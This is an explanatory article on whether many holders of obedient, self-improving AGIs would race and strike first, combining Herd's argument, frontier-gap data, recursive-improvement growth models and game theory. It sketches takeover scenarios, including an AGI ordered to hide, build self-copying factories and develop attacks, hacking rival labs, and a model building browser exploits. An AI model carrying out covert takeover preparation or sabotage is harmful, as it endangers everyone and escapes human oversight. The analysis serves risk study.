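# Competition among many holders of AGI and the pressure to speed up self-improvement

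## What is the scenario, and what does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The same system could keep a firm's accounts and diagnose a patient's rash. Writing on the dangers of AGI mostly concerns two outcomes: a system that escapes human control, or a single government or company that uses an obedient system to rule everyone else. A third possibility, that many separate actors each have an obedient system, has had less attention. Those actors could coexist, roughly as countries do, or each could feel it had to make its own system smarter quickly because the others might be doing the same.

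The worry arises because an AGI could do AI research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. If the process goes far enough, it ends in superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The holder of an AGI is the person, company or state that controls it and whose orders it follows. A world with several holders of comparable power is multipolar, and a world under one dominant holder is unipolar.

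### A hundred obedient AGIs

The thought experiment comes from the comments under a blog post. In July 2024, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published an interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that the obvious remedy, a powerful organisation in charge of all AI, might turn into a world government that nobody could escape.

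Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people give them), discussed the interview in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* (LessWrong, August 2024). He came to share some of Buterin's fear, and explained why he expects the first AGIs to take orders. He argues that people who run AGI projects like power, and would rather have a system that follows their instructions than one that serves everyone's combined values. They would also have a respectable excuse, since they could tell an obedient system to shut down when it starts to misread what people want from it. Herd expects governments to step in and take the key decisions before the systems become superintelligent.

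A reader asked whether there might be a middle way, with a hundred AGIs that each obey their holder. Most governments would have one, and maybe some companies and rich individuals would too. Ordinary people would rent access, within limits. No holder would have more than half of the total power, and ideally no more than a fifth. Any one system could in theory destroy everything, but the other ninety-nine would oppose it. Since the AGIs would know one another's strength almost exactly, the weaker side in a quarrel would give way without a fight.

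Herd replied that he wished this were true. He thought a world with a hundred holders of AGI would be too unstable to last more than a few years, and he expected self-improving AGI to produce very bad equilibria "even when the total situation is far from zero-sum".

Herd grants that the holders of AGI could all become vastly richer by cooperating, so their situation is not zero-sum (one in which whatever one side gains, the others lose). But he argues that a large common gain does not by itself produce cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, when everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. That equilibrium is good for everyone, but some equilibria leave everyone worse off than they could be. This can happen when each actor has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for it whatever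 the others do. A spectator at a football match sees better standing than sitting, whatever the people in front do, so everyone stands. They all end up with tired legs and no better view than if all had sat, though nobody meant any harm. Herd thinks AGI holders would be in much the same position, with much more to lose.

### The argument in steps

Herd wrote the comment as a rough sketch, and warned that some of it would sound like science fiction. Put in order, it runs like this:

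1. Many holders, a hundred for the sake of argument, each control an AGI that obeys them and can improve itself.
2. Each holder wants its system smarter as soon as possible. A smarter system can do more good, as the holder understands good, and it also serves better for defence or attack if another holder turns hostile. Some of the systems soon become superintelligent and invent technologies that people cannot easily foresee.
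3. Each holder at least draws up plans to develop and deploy new weapons quickly, even if all have agreed to build none. Probably each builds a few as a deterrent.
4. Attack is easier than defence, because blowing something up is physically easier than making it withstand an explosion.
5. Sooner or later some holder finds it tempting to strike first. Cooperation offers a share of a very large pie, while victory offers control of the whole future.
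6. The fewer holders there are, the easier it is to reach a stable peace.

The pressure to speed up self-improvement begins when holders want smarter systems, before any of them has thought of fighting. A holder who wants to cure diseases and one who fears the other holders will both order their AGIs to improve themselves. Holders who make weapons plans are likewise doing what seems sensible to them.

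The weapons don't have to be exotic either. Herd mentions drones with ordinary explosives, and strikes from orbit whose damage the attacker can adjust. In his most extreme example, a holder sends a "seed" spacecraft out of the solar system and then makes the Sun explode, leaving one superintelligence and no rivals. The physics is pure speculation, but the example includes a mechanism that would apply equally to more ordinary weapons. A holder who wants to know whether rivals could carry out such an attack has to research it, and may learn how to do it in the process.

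Herd assumes that most of the holders are sane and well-intentioned, but he thinks their different ideologies and ideas of a good future could still give them a motive to use their weapons. He doubts that fear of retaliation would restrain a hundred holders as it has restrained a few nuclear states, especially if an attacker could hide or frame someone else. Another reader objected that the holders would merge their interests instead, since war wastes what they could share through a bargain. Herd answered that the waste is short-term, and that a holder who cares mainly about the very long run may consider even a ruinous war worthwhile for the sake of what comes after.

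### From a comment to a fuller case

According to the comment, the subject probably deserved a whole post. On 23 August 2024, eighteen days after the post that started the discussion, Herd published one titled *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* It begins earlier in the scenario, with how a world with one AGI becomes a world with many.

The first holder of AGI could in principle stop anyone else from building it, a decisive move called a "pivotal act". Herd doubts that this would happen. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will have to use conventional means, such as breaking into rival projects' computers to sabotage them and then watching for new projects. A weak attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. He thinks governments would be more likely than companies to make an attempt, and more likely to start a war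 by doing so. In the scenario, AGIs capable of self-improvement therefore spread until one holder tells its system to hide and prepare a takeover. The system sets up factories that can copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and uses them to become smarter. It works on new methods of attack until it has one that will succeed with consequences its holder can accept.

Herd likens competition among AGI holders to a prisoner's dilemma that is not repeated and keeps gaining players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor's best choice, whatever the others do, leads to a result that all of them like less than mutual restraint. Spectators who stand up in a stadium to see better face a milder version, because the same people come back every Saturday and can agree to sit, and glare at anyone who breaks the agreement. An AGI holder who wins outright, however, never has to face the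 others again.

The growing number of holders adds a separate risk. Suppose each holder has a one per cent chance of attempting a takeover in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one tries is then about 5 per cent a year with five holders and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Herd gives no such figures, and real holders' choices would not be independent, because they would watch and influence one another. But the calculation shows why he cares so much about the number of holders, since adding more can make an attempt more likely even if none becomes more aggressive.

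One reader objected that the post's argument was inconsistent. If the first attack wins, it is a successful pivotal act, so pivotal acts cannot be very hard. If they are too hard, an attacker cannot stop new rivals from appearing, and striking first brings no lasting advantage. Herd answered that an act can be difficult and still succeed. People might put it off because it would be bloody, and so end up with something bloodier, perhaps carried out by the worst holder instead of the best. This answer is consistent, but it requires the argument to assume more. Attack has to be unattractive enough at the start that the first holder lets others catch up, and attractive enough later that one of the many holders goes ahead.

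The post also lists ways disaster could be avoided. A small group of holders with similar values could carry out a pivotal act together and then prevent others from following them. The nuclear standoff, backed by non-proliferation agreements, resembles the scenario and has not yet ended in disaster, though it has only nine participants. A coalition of loosely cooperating holders could monitor everyone else for signs of a hidden project, possibly using privacy-preserving encryption, though Herd is unsure that such a scheme can be built. Finally, if enough people come to think the scenario is likely, they may work harder to avoid it.

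Within two days he had added a conclusion based on the discussion. He found none of the readers' suggestions workable. He thought humanity could probably survive a few superintelligences under a few governments for a time, but not indefinitely, unless the systems themselves found ways to coordinate that no human has yet thought of. He hoped the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI about world politics might see the danger clearly enough to declare a moratorium on further AGI and share the benefits widely so that other governments would accept it. He also admitted that coordination was not really his field.

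In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Herd is more pessimistic than before about scenarios with only a few AGI holders. He keeps the one-shot dilemma but finds it fairly unlikely that even a few near-equal holders would reach a half-stable balance. He expects the leaders to sabotage the other projects on the advice of their own AGIs. The one exception he finds fairly plausible is the United States and China advancing in parallel, with nuclear weapons to deter sabotage. He also argues more generally that a balance of power cannot settle while the players' abilities, and therefore the rules of the game, keep changing.

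He then suggests that secure control by one person or a small group may be the least bad option within reach, although he would prefer a slowdown or a pause. His debating partner, who writes as cousin_it, expects rule by one or a few people to turn out terribly. A reader can accept the whole argument about instability and still prefer the risks of a hundred holders to the risks of one, because the choice also depends on what a ruler without rivals would do.

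### What kind of claim each step makes

Two of the argument's steps are empirical. Whether many actors will hold obedient AGIs depends on the cost of the technology, how well alignment works and what governments allow. Whether attack is easier than defence depends on physics and engineering, and the answer may differ between, say, computer networks and living bodies.

The race itself is mostly a matter of game theory. The question is whether each holder benefits from speeding up whatever the others do, given what the holders want and what they can do to one another. The same kind of reasoning applies to weapons plans under an agreement not to build weapons. A formal model can give an exact answer for the gains and losses its author assumes, but whether those match the real ones is again an empirical question.

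Holders' values have a mild effect on the pressure that comes from wanting to do good, since holders who agreed on what is good would have less reason to hurry ahead of one another. Values matter far more to the temptation to strike first, which depends on how strongly a holder prefers the whole future to a share of it and how much that holder minds the deaths along the way. Herd thinks some holder could well put the long run first. The reader who proposed a merger thought it very unlikely that people care more about owning the future than about loss of life in the present.

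The preference for fewer holders depends on all of these points. If attack were no easier than defence, holders would have much less reason to strike first, and it would be less clear that five holders would be safer than a hundred. Holders would still want smarter systems, because having an enemy is not the only reason to want a more capable AGI.

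## Could there be a hundred holders, and would they stay level?

In the thought experiment, each of a hundred holders has an AGI. This could mean that each has a copy of a strong system and enough machines to run it, or that each also has the computing power to improve that system as fast as anyone else can. Copies could reach a hundred holders fairly easily. But improving the most capable systems of the day takes resources that few actors have, so only those few can really race one another in self-improvement.

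### Running a copy and building a successor

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. If the developer of an AGI published its weights, or a thief put them online, the other ninety-nine holders could have the system within days.

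Each holder would need enough hardware to run its AGI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, it needs three terabytes of memory, nearly two hundred times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A government or a large company could afford that, but serving the public is harder. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the previous version, Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough machines to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Its plan to publish the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines.

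Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continued, an AGI that only a state could run at first would have an equal on a home computer within a year or so.

A small holder could have an AGI with the knowledge to build its successor but lack the chips to do it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes a small trial in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI model to train the largest language model it could, from scratch, in the environment it had. The model did so after a single prompt without detailed guidance, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, apparently with some success. The new model was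 still far weaker than the one that had trained it, which did not surprise him, because a model's quality depends so much on the scale of its training.

### How many are at the front, and how far behind are the rest?

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition of "frontier". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. That is a generous list of firms that consider themselves at or near the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models in 2025 and described the open-weight field as much more crowded.

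By the autumn of 2026 the leaders were close together. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index that combines many tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's index, Google's model tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, three points behind GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The order changed again on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026).

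Open-weight developers were close behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, above GPT-6 Astra and behind only one closed model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. He took each open-weight model's score on a scale that allows comparison over time, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagship models he lists trailed by two to six months at launch.

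Other measurements give longer lags, and the type of test makes a good deal of difference:

- Across general abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 had been three.
- For cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months back in October 2026.
- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open-weight models on cyber tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
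- An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

The last comparison suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. All these figures also leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A holder who relies on published weights is therefore probably more than 93 days behind the true leader.

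Chips are harder to spread than weights. By the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But owning chips and building models are partly separate businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A rich latecomer could in principle rent some of the rest.

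There is not room for a hundred such latecomers, though. If one developer uses 10 to 15 per cent of all AI chips, the world can equip only six to ten developers on that scale, with none left over for anyone else. An equal split among a hundred would give each 1 per cent, at most a tenth of OpenAI's share. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that pace, 1 per cent of it would be about as much as OpenAI had in 2025 after two and a half years, but the leaders' capacity would also have grown tenfold. Growth in supply could therefore give a hundred holders enough to run an AGI, and eventually even to build one, without bringing them any closer to the leaders.

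If computing power is a fair measure, no single developer in 2025 exceeded a fifth of the total, the stricter limit in the thought experiment. Computing power is more concentrated by country. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If governments step in as Herd expects, and the American government takes control of every chip on its territory, it will hold well over half of the total, the looser limit.

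### Does AI already speed up AI research?

By late 2026 AI systems did some of the work of improving AI, but accounts of how much this mattered differ even within one company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Google's assessors found that some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

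On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems had helped researchers design models, generate training data and find errors, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

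Both statements can be true. If AI halves the time needed for a stage that takes up a fifth of a project, the project gets only a tenth shorter, even if the people who work on that stage are impressed. Progress may also have sped up between October and late November. Executives also have reasons to make their products sound impressive. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is in order when AI companies may soon go public at very high valuations, but he warns against too much of it. He adds that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. If it includes cases where humans still do some of the steps, it is already happening. It is much less clear that an AI system could design and create a significantly better successor on its own.

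Outside evidence is limited. Claude Fable 5.2's score was higher than the recent trend would have predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues treat this as a single data point, not as proof that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch's researchers gave six models eleven realistic tasks from their own jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, to see whether the models could replace them. Mantell and Stewart report that the answer was "not yet".

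In *When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 essay that Conitzer quotes, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic expect that even if the process did close, it would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. The essay nevertheless encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology. Such bottlenecks matter for rivalry too, because a holder could be far ahead in the laboratory for some time before it had the factories or weapons to use its lead.

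### Do small leads grow?

Suppose AI systems do come to carry out most of the research. Whether the leader then pulls away depends on how strongly a system's ability feeds back into its own improvement. A simple growth law shows the possibilities:

dA/dt = A^φ

Here A is a system's ability at AI research, and dA/dt is how fast that ability rises. The exponent φ (phi) sets the strength of the feedback. When ability doubles, the speed rises by about 41 per cent if φ is 0.5, doubles if φ is 1, and quadruples if φ is 2. Suppose two holders start with abilities of 1.1 and 1, so one leads by 10 per cent.

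With φ = 0.5, the leader's relative lead gradually disappears. By time 10 the two holders' abilities are about 36.6 and 36, a ratio of 1.02. With φ = 1, both grow exponentially and the ratio stays at 1.1. With φ = 2, the leader reaches 110 by time 0.9 while the follower reaches 10, a ratio of 11. At time 0.91 the formula makes the leader's ability infinite. No real system could reach that, but the leader would be far stronger than the follower well before then.

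Unlike the ratio, the lag in time is nearly the same in all three cases, between 0.09 and 0.10 time units. It also stays constant within each case, because both holders obey the same law and the follower retraces the leader's path. A steady three-month lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore compatible with a lead that is becoming insignificant and with one that is about to become decisive, and one needs the exponent to tell which.

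Nobody seems to have a firm value for how strongly AI improvements lead to further improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) splits the question into two quantities. The recursive gain measures how much more productive research becomes when the AI that helps with it improves, counting only the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Hardening measures how much more difficult further progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. Dividing the gain by the hardening gives a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of systems, and if it is below 1, the effects die down.

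Without delays, and with both quantities held constant, Burtsev's model becomes the growth law above, with φ equal to 1 plus the gain minus the hardening. If a system 1 per cent more capable makes research 1.5 per cent more productive, but the added difficulty reduces productivity by 0.5 per cent, the reproduction number is 3 and φ is 2. With a gain of 0.5 and a hardening of 1, the reproduction number and φ are both 0.5. Proportional leads grow exactly when the reproduction number exceeds 1.

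AI methods keep improving, but the existing evidence does not separate the gain from the hardening, and Burtsev says that no direct empirical estimate constrains the values he uses. He also warns that rapid progress alone is poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1. More money, chips and researchers can make progress fast while the number stays below 1, and a process that has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. The number can also fall back below 1, because in his model progress gets harder without limit as a research approach nears exhaustion. This always ends the self-amplifying phase unless somebody finds a new approach.

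### When findings travel between laboratories

The two holders in the growth example never learn from each other, but real holders publish papers, hire one another's staff, train models on the output of stronger models and sometimes steal. Copying narrows the gap between a follower and the leader, and its effect also depends on φ.

Suppose the follower copies the leader, gaining twice the remaining gap per unit of time on top of its own progress. With φ = 1, any amount of copying shrinks the leader's proportional advantage towards zero. With φ = 2, copying only delays the widening of the lead. The lead narrows from 10 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, then starts to widen at around time 0.45, when the follower's own rate of growth overtakes the rate of copying. At time 0.9 the leader is about 2.3 times as able as the follower, compared with 11 times without copying. When feedback is strong,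 followers would have to copy faster and faster to keep level. Stealing the leader's weights resets the ratio to 1 at once, provided that the thief has the chips to use them.

Burtsev simulates such exchange in three networks of three actors each, which differ in how much the actors learn from one another and how hard they work. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, his model reaches AGI in 2050, a year he chose to roughly match expert surveys, and superintelligence 72 years later. He places AGI halfway to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence four fifths of the way. He calls all the strategic settings illustrative.

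| Network | Settings | Years from 2026 to first AGI | Years to first superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Strong internal feedback, little exchange, normal effort | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | Weaker internal feedback, much exchange, effort a fifth below normal | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | Uneven exchange between blocs, slow transmission, effort a fifth above normal | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

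The closed laboratories reach AGI around 2036 and superintelligence six years later. Their abilities drift apart because the leader starts with a reproduction number of 1 and the others start below it. Under global competition, AGI arrives sooner, in about 2035, and superintelligence follows in about 2039. Burtsev assumes that competition brings extra effort and does not derive this from anyone's incentives, so the result shows how much a given increase in effort would matter, but not whether rivalry makes holders work harder. A baseline earlier than 2050 would make every date in the table earlier.

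Surprisingly, the open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed laboratories need, even though its members put in the least effort and none could sustain self-amplifying progress alone. Each member's findings make the others more productive, and some of that benefit returns to the member that shared them.

With a hundred holders this effect could be large. Suppose identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and 0.01 from the work of each of the others. Three of them together have a reproduction number of 0.72, so improvements die down. A hundred have 0.7 plus 99 times 0.01, or 1.69, so improvements amplify themselves strongly. Any one laboratory's lead would still fade, because a lead has a reproduction number of only 0.69. The holders would therefore stay level and speed up together. This assumes that each laboratory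 discovers something the other ninety-nine don't already know. If they all tried the same ideas, their combined reproduction number would be much lower.

So sharing findings may keep holders more equal but also speed up the whole process. Keeping findings secret slows the group but lets the holder with the strongest internal feedback pull ahead.

Limited computing power could delay some developers. In one variant of the model, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs a hundred times the computing power of AGI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, so the hundredfold increase alone would take about 18 years. The limit never slows developers who have eight times the capacity they need at the moment of AGI, because software progresses slowly enough for construction to keep up. Those with only twice what they need have to wait for more capacity before they reach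 superintelligence. If capacity instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as recent additions have, the hundredfold increase would take about five years.

A chip shortage makes a leader easier to catch, at least for a rival with just as many chips, but it makes it harder for small holders to catch up. If everyone soon knows how to build the best system and the ability to run it depends only on chips, holders will rank by their share of the chips, and most of a hundred holders would have almost none.

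### A likelier hundred

If a hundred holders were divided in roughly the proportions of late 2026, perhaps four or five companies, most of them American, would be at the frontier, within months of one another, and improving their own systems. Ten or so more, several of them Chinese, would follow a few months behind and publish much of what they made. New entrants might join them; Conitzer names four start-ups working on self-improvement, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. The remaining eighty or so holders, including most of the governments, would adapt models built by others to local needs and have no say in when the next one arrived. If the developers stopped publishing weights, perhaps because a government regarded them as military secrets, the gap could grow from months to years.

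Such followers could hardly race to superintelligence, but they could still do harm. Epoch's researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, published fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an offline test, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Many more holders may therefore be able to threaten others than to lead.

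How safe a follower feels will depend on how fast the leaders move. In the fastest of Burtsev's single-system scenarios, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 164 days, so a follower 93 days behind would be barely past AGI when the leader became superintelligent. Among his closed laboratories the same step takes more than six years, and 93 days is about 4 per cent of that. Followers can wait for the next release if they expect the slow version, but expecting the fast one gives them a motive to act while they still can.

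## Is starting self-improvement a prisoner's dilemma?

A holder who can start recursive self-improvement has to decide without knowing what the others will do. People often describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be safer if nobody started, yet each holder seems to do better by starting. Participants disagreed about this description at a meeting held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026. Conitzer, who attended, wrote a small game to find out when it is true.

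Two players, A and B, each either start RSI or hold back. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and each process started does both players an expected harm of r, measured in the same units. For example, if a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good, a 0.75 per cent chance of one gives r = 0.75. If neither player starts, both get 0. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r. The table shows A's payoff, then B's, for three levels of harm.

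| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A starts | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| Only B starts | −0.25, 0.75 | −0.75, 0.25 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| Both start | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 |

When r is 0.25, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up better off than if neither had started. When r is 0.75, starting is still the dominant strategy: it gives A 0.25 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if B starts. But this is now a prisoner's dilemma, because both players end up with −0.5 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. When r is 1.5, starting harms the starter more than it benefits them, so even selfish players will hold back without a treaty if they estimate the risk correctly.

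Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so starting is the dominant strategy when r is below 1. If both start, each player's payoff changes by 1 − 2r, so when r is above 0.5, both are worse off than if neither had started. With two players and additive risk, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1.

### The flammable house

The risks from two RSI processes may not be additive. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, depending on some fact about AI that nobody yet knows. A second process would then add no risk, and each player would get 1 − r if both start. With r = 1.5, that is −0.5 instead of −2, and the rest of the column stays the same.

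This one change removes the dominant strategy. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −0.5 by starting, so it holds back too. If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −1.5 by holding back, so it starts too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. Both hunters prefer the stag, but hunting hares is also an equilibrium because neither gains by switching to the stag alone.

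Trust can keep both players from starting self-improvement in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player starts even when certain that the other will hold back.

Conitzer tells a different story for the same payoffs. Two neighbours who like candles share a house whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. If so, a single candle will burn down the whole house, and a second makes no difference. Neither would light one if living there alone, but a neighbour who sees candles burning next door might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds this equilibrium crazy, and the best explanation he can think of is habit. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles, and today the shop has only huge ones. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pushing ahead. He thinks people should still be able to coordinate on the safer course, and that the right model of the risk probably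 lies somewhere between the two versions.

### From two players to a hundred

Conitzer stops at two players. The extension to n players that follows is not his, though it uses his payoffs.

Take additive risk first, and suppose that k of the other players start. A player who also starts gets 1 − (k + 1)r, and one who holds back gets −kr. The difference is 1 − r for every k, so starting is dominant for r below 1, as before. If all n players start, each gets 1 − nr, which is worse than 0 when r is above 1/n. The prisoner's dilemma therefore covers the range

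1/n < r < 1

With a hundred players, starting is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.01 and 1. At r = 0.25, two players both come out ahead if they start, but a hundred players end up with −24 each. Each starter gains 1 and does 0.25 damage to every player, including itself, for a total of 25. If a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good, the dilemma begins when each process has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing one.

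Conitzer sets the benefit of another player's RSI to zero because its value does not affect his argument, but with a hundred players that value can matter a good deal. Suppose each player's RSI also gives every other player a benefit of 0.3, perhaps through new medicines. If all start, each player then gets 1 + 99 × 0.3 − 100r, and the dilemma arises only when r exceeds about 0.31.

Now suppose that one process is as risky as a hundred. A player who starts gets 1 − r for certain. A player who holds back gets 0 if nobody else starts, and −r otherwise. If each of the others starts with probability q, independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^(n−1). Holding back is then better when

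−r[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] > 1 − r

(1 − q)^(n−1) > 1/r

q < 1 − (1/r)^(1/(n−1))

With r = 1.5, a player has to be more than two-thirds sure that nobody else will start, however many players there are. In a larger group, this requires a lower q, the chance that any given player starts. With one other player, q must be below one third, and with ninety-nine others it must be below 1 − (2/3)^(1/99), or about 0.4 per cent.

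A holder who thinks each of the others is 99 per cent likely to hold back would also hold back in a game of two. In a game of a hundred, the same holder would start, because small chances add up, as with the yearly takeover attempts, and the chance that at least one of the others starts is about 63 per cent. The table shows how likely each of the others can be to start before a player would start too.

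| Harm r | 2 players | 5 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 68% | 4.5% |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It adds that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be sufficient, because the worse a race would be for everyone, the less sure each state has to be that the other is complying. The table supports this for two players. At r = 10, holding back makes sense even if the other side is more likely than not to cheat. But with a hundred players, each can tolerate only slightly more doubt about the others, even when a race would do much more harm.

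Independence is a strong assumption, however. If the other ninety-nine always acted alike, all starting or all holding back, the limit at r = 1.5 would again be one third. Real holders would fall somewhere between these two cases, since they read the same news and watch one another.

If the risks partly overlap, the number of players can change the kind of game. Suppose each process has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a single catastrophe in which everyone would lose 15. A lone process then has r = 1.5. A second adds only 1.35, because the first may cause the catastrophe anyway, and a fifth adds 0.98. With four players or fewer, no player ever gains by starting. With five or more, everyone starting is an equilibrium, because once the others have started, one more process harms its owner slightly less than it benefits them.

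### A prize for coming first

In Conitzer's game, the benefit of starting does not depend on who else starts. Many writers on an AGI race assume instead that most of the benefit goes to whoever reaches AGI first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model such a race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

In one model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI, and the first to build it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe, and this loss is the same whether one or both accelerate.

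Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Against a rival who is accelerating, the country bears c in any case, so speeding up always pays. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Say that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the better chance of winning is worth 2. With c = 1, a country gets 7 for accelerating alone, 6 if neither accelerates, 5 if both do, and 3 if only its rival does. That is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, the same four outcomes are worth 5, 6, 3 and 1, and a country that trusts its rival would rather stay at the baseline pace. So the dilemma in the report's title is only one of two possible results. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are stuck in it if both believe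 that the advantage of being first outweighs the risk.

They leave larger numbers of players to future work. Under their payoffs, adding players could make the temptation to accelerate either weaker or stronger. With x = 0.25, an accelerating country is three times as likely to win as one at the baseline pace. If the same ratio held among a hundred countries, a lone accelerator would raise its chance of winning from 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent, which is worth only about 0.16 in the example. With c = 1, the prisoner's dilemma between two countries would then become a stag hunt among a hundred. But if accelerating made victory certain, it would be worth 7.9 among a hundred countries and only 4 between two. Whether more players weaken or strengthen the temptation therefore depends largely on whether one holder could leave all the others behind.

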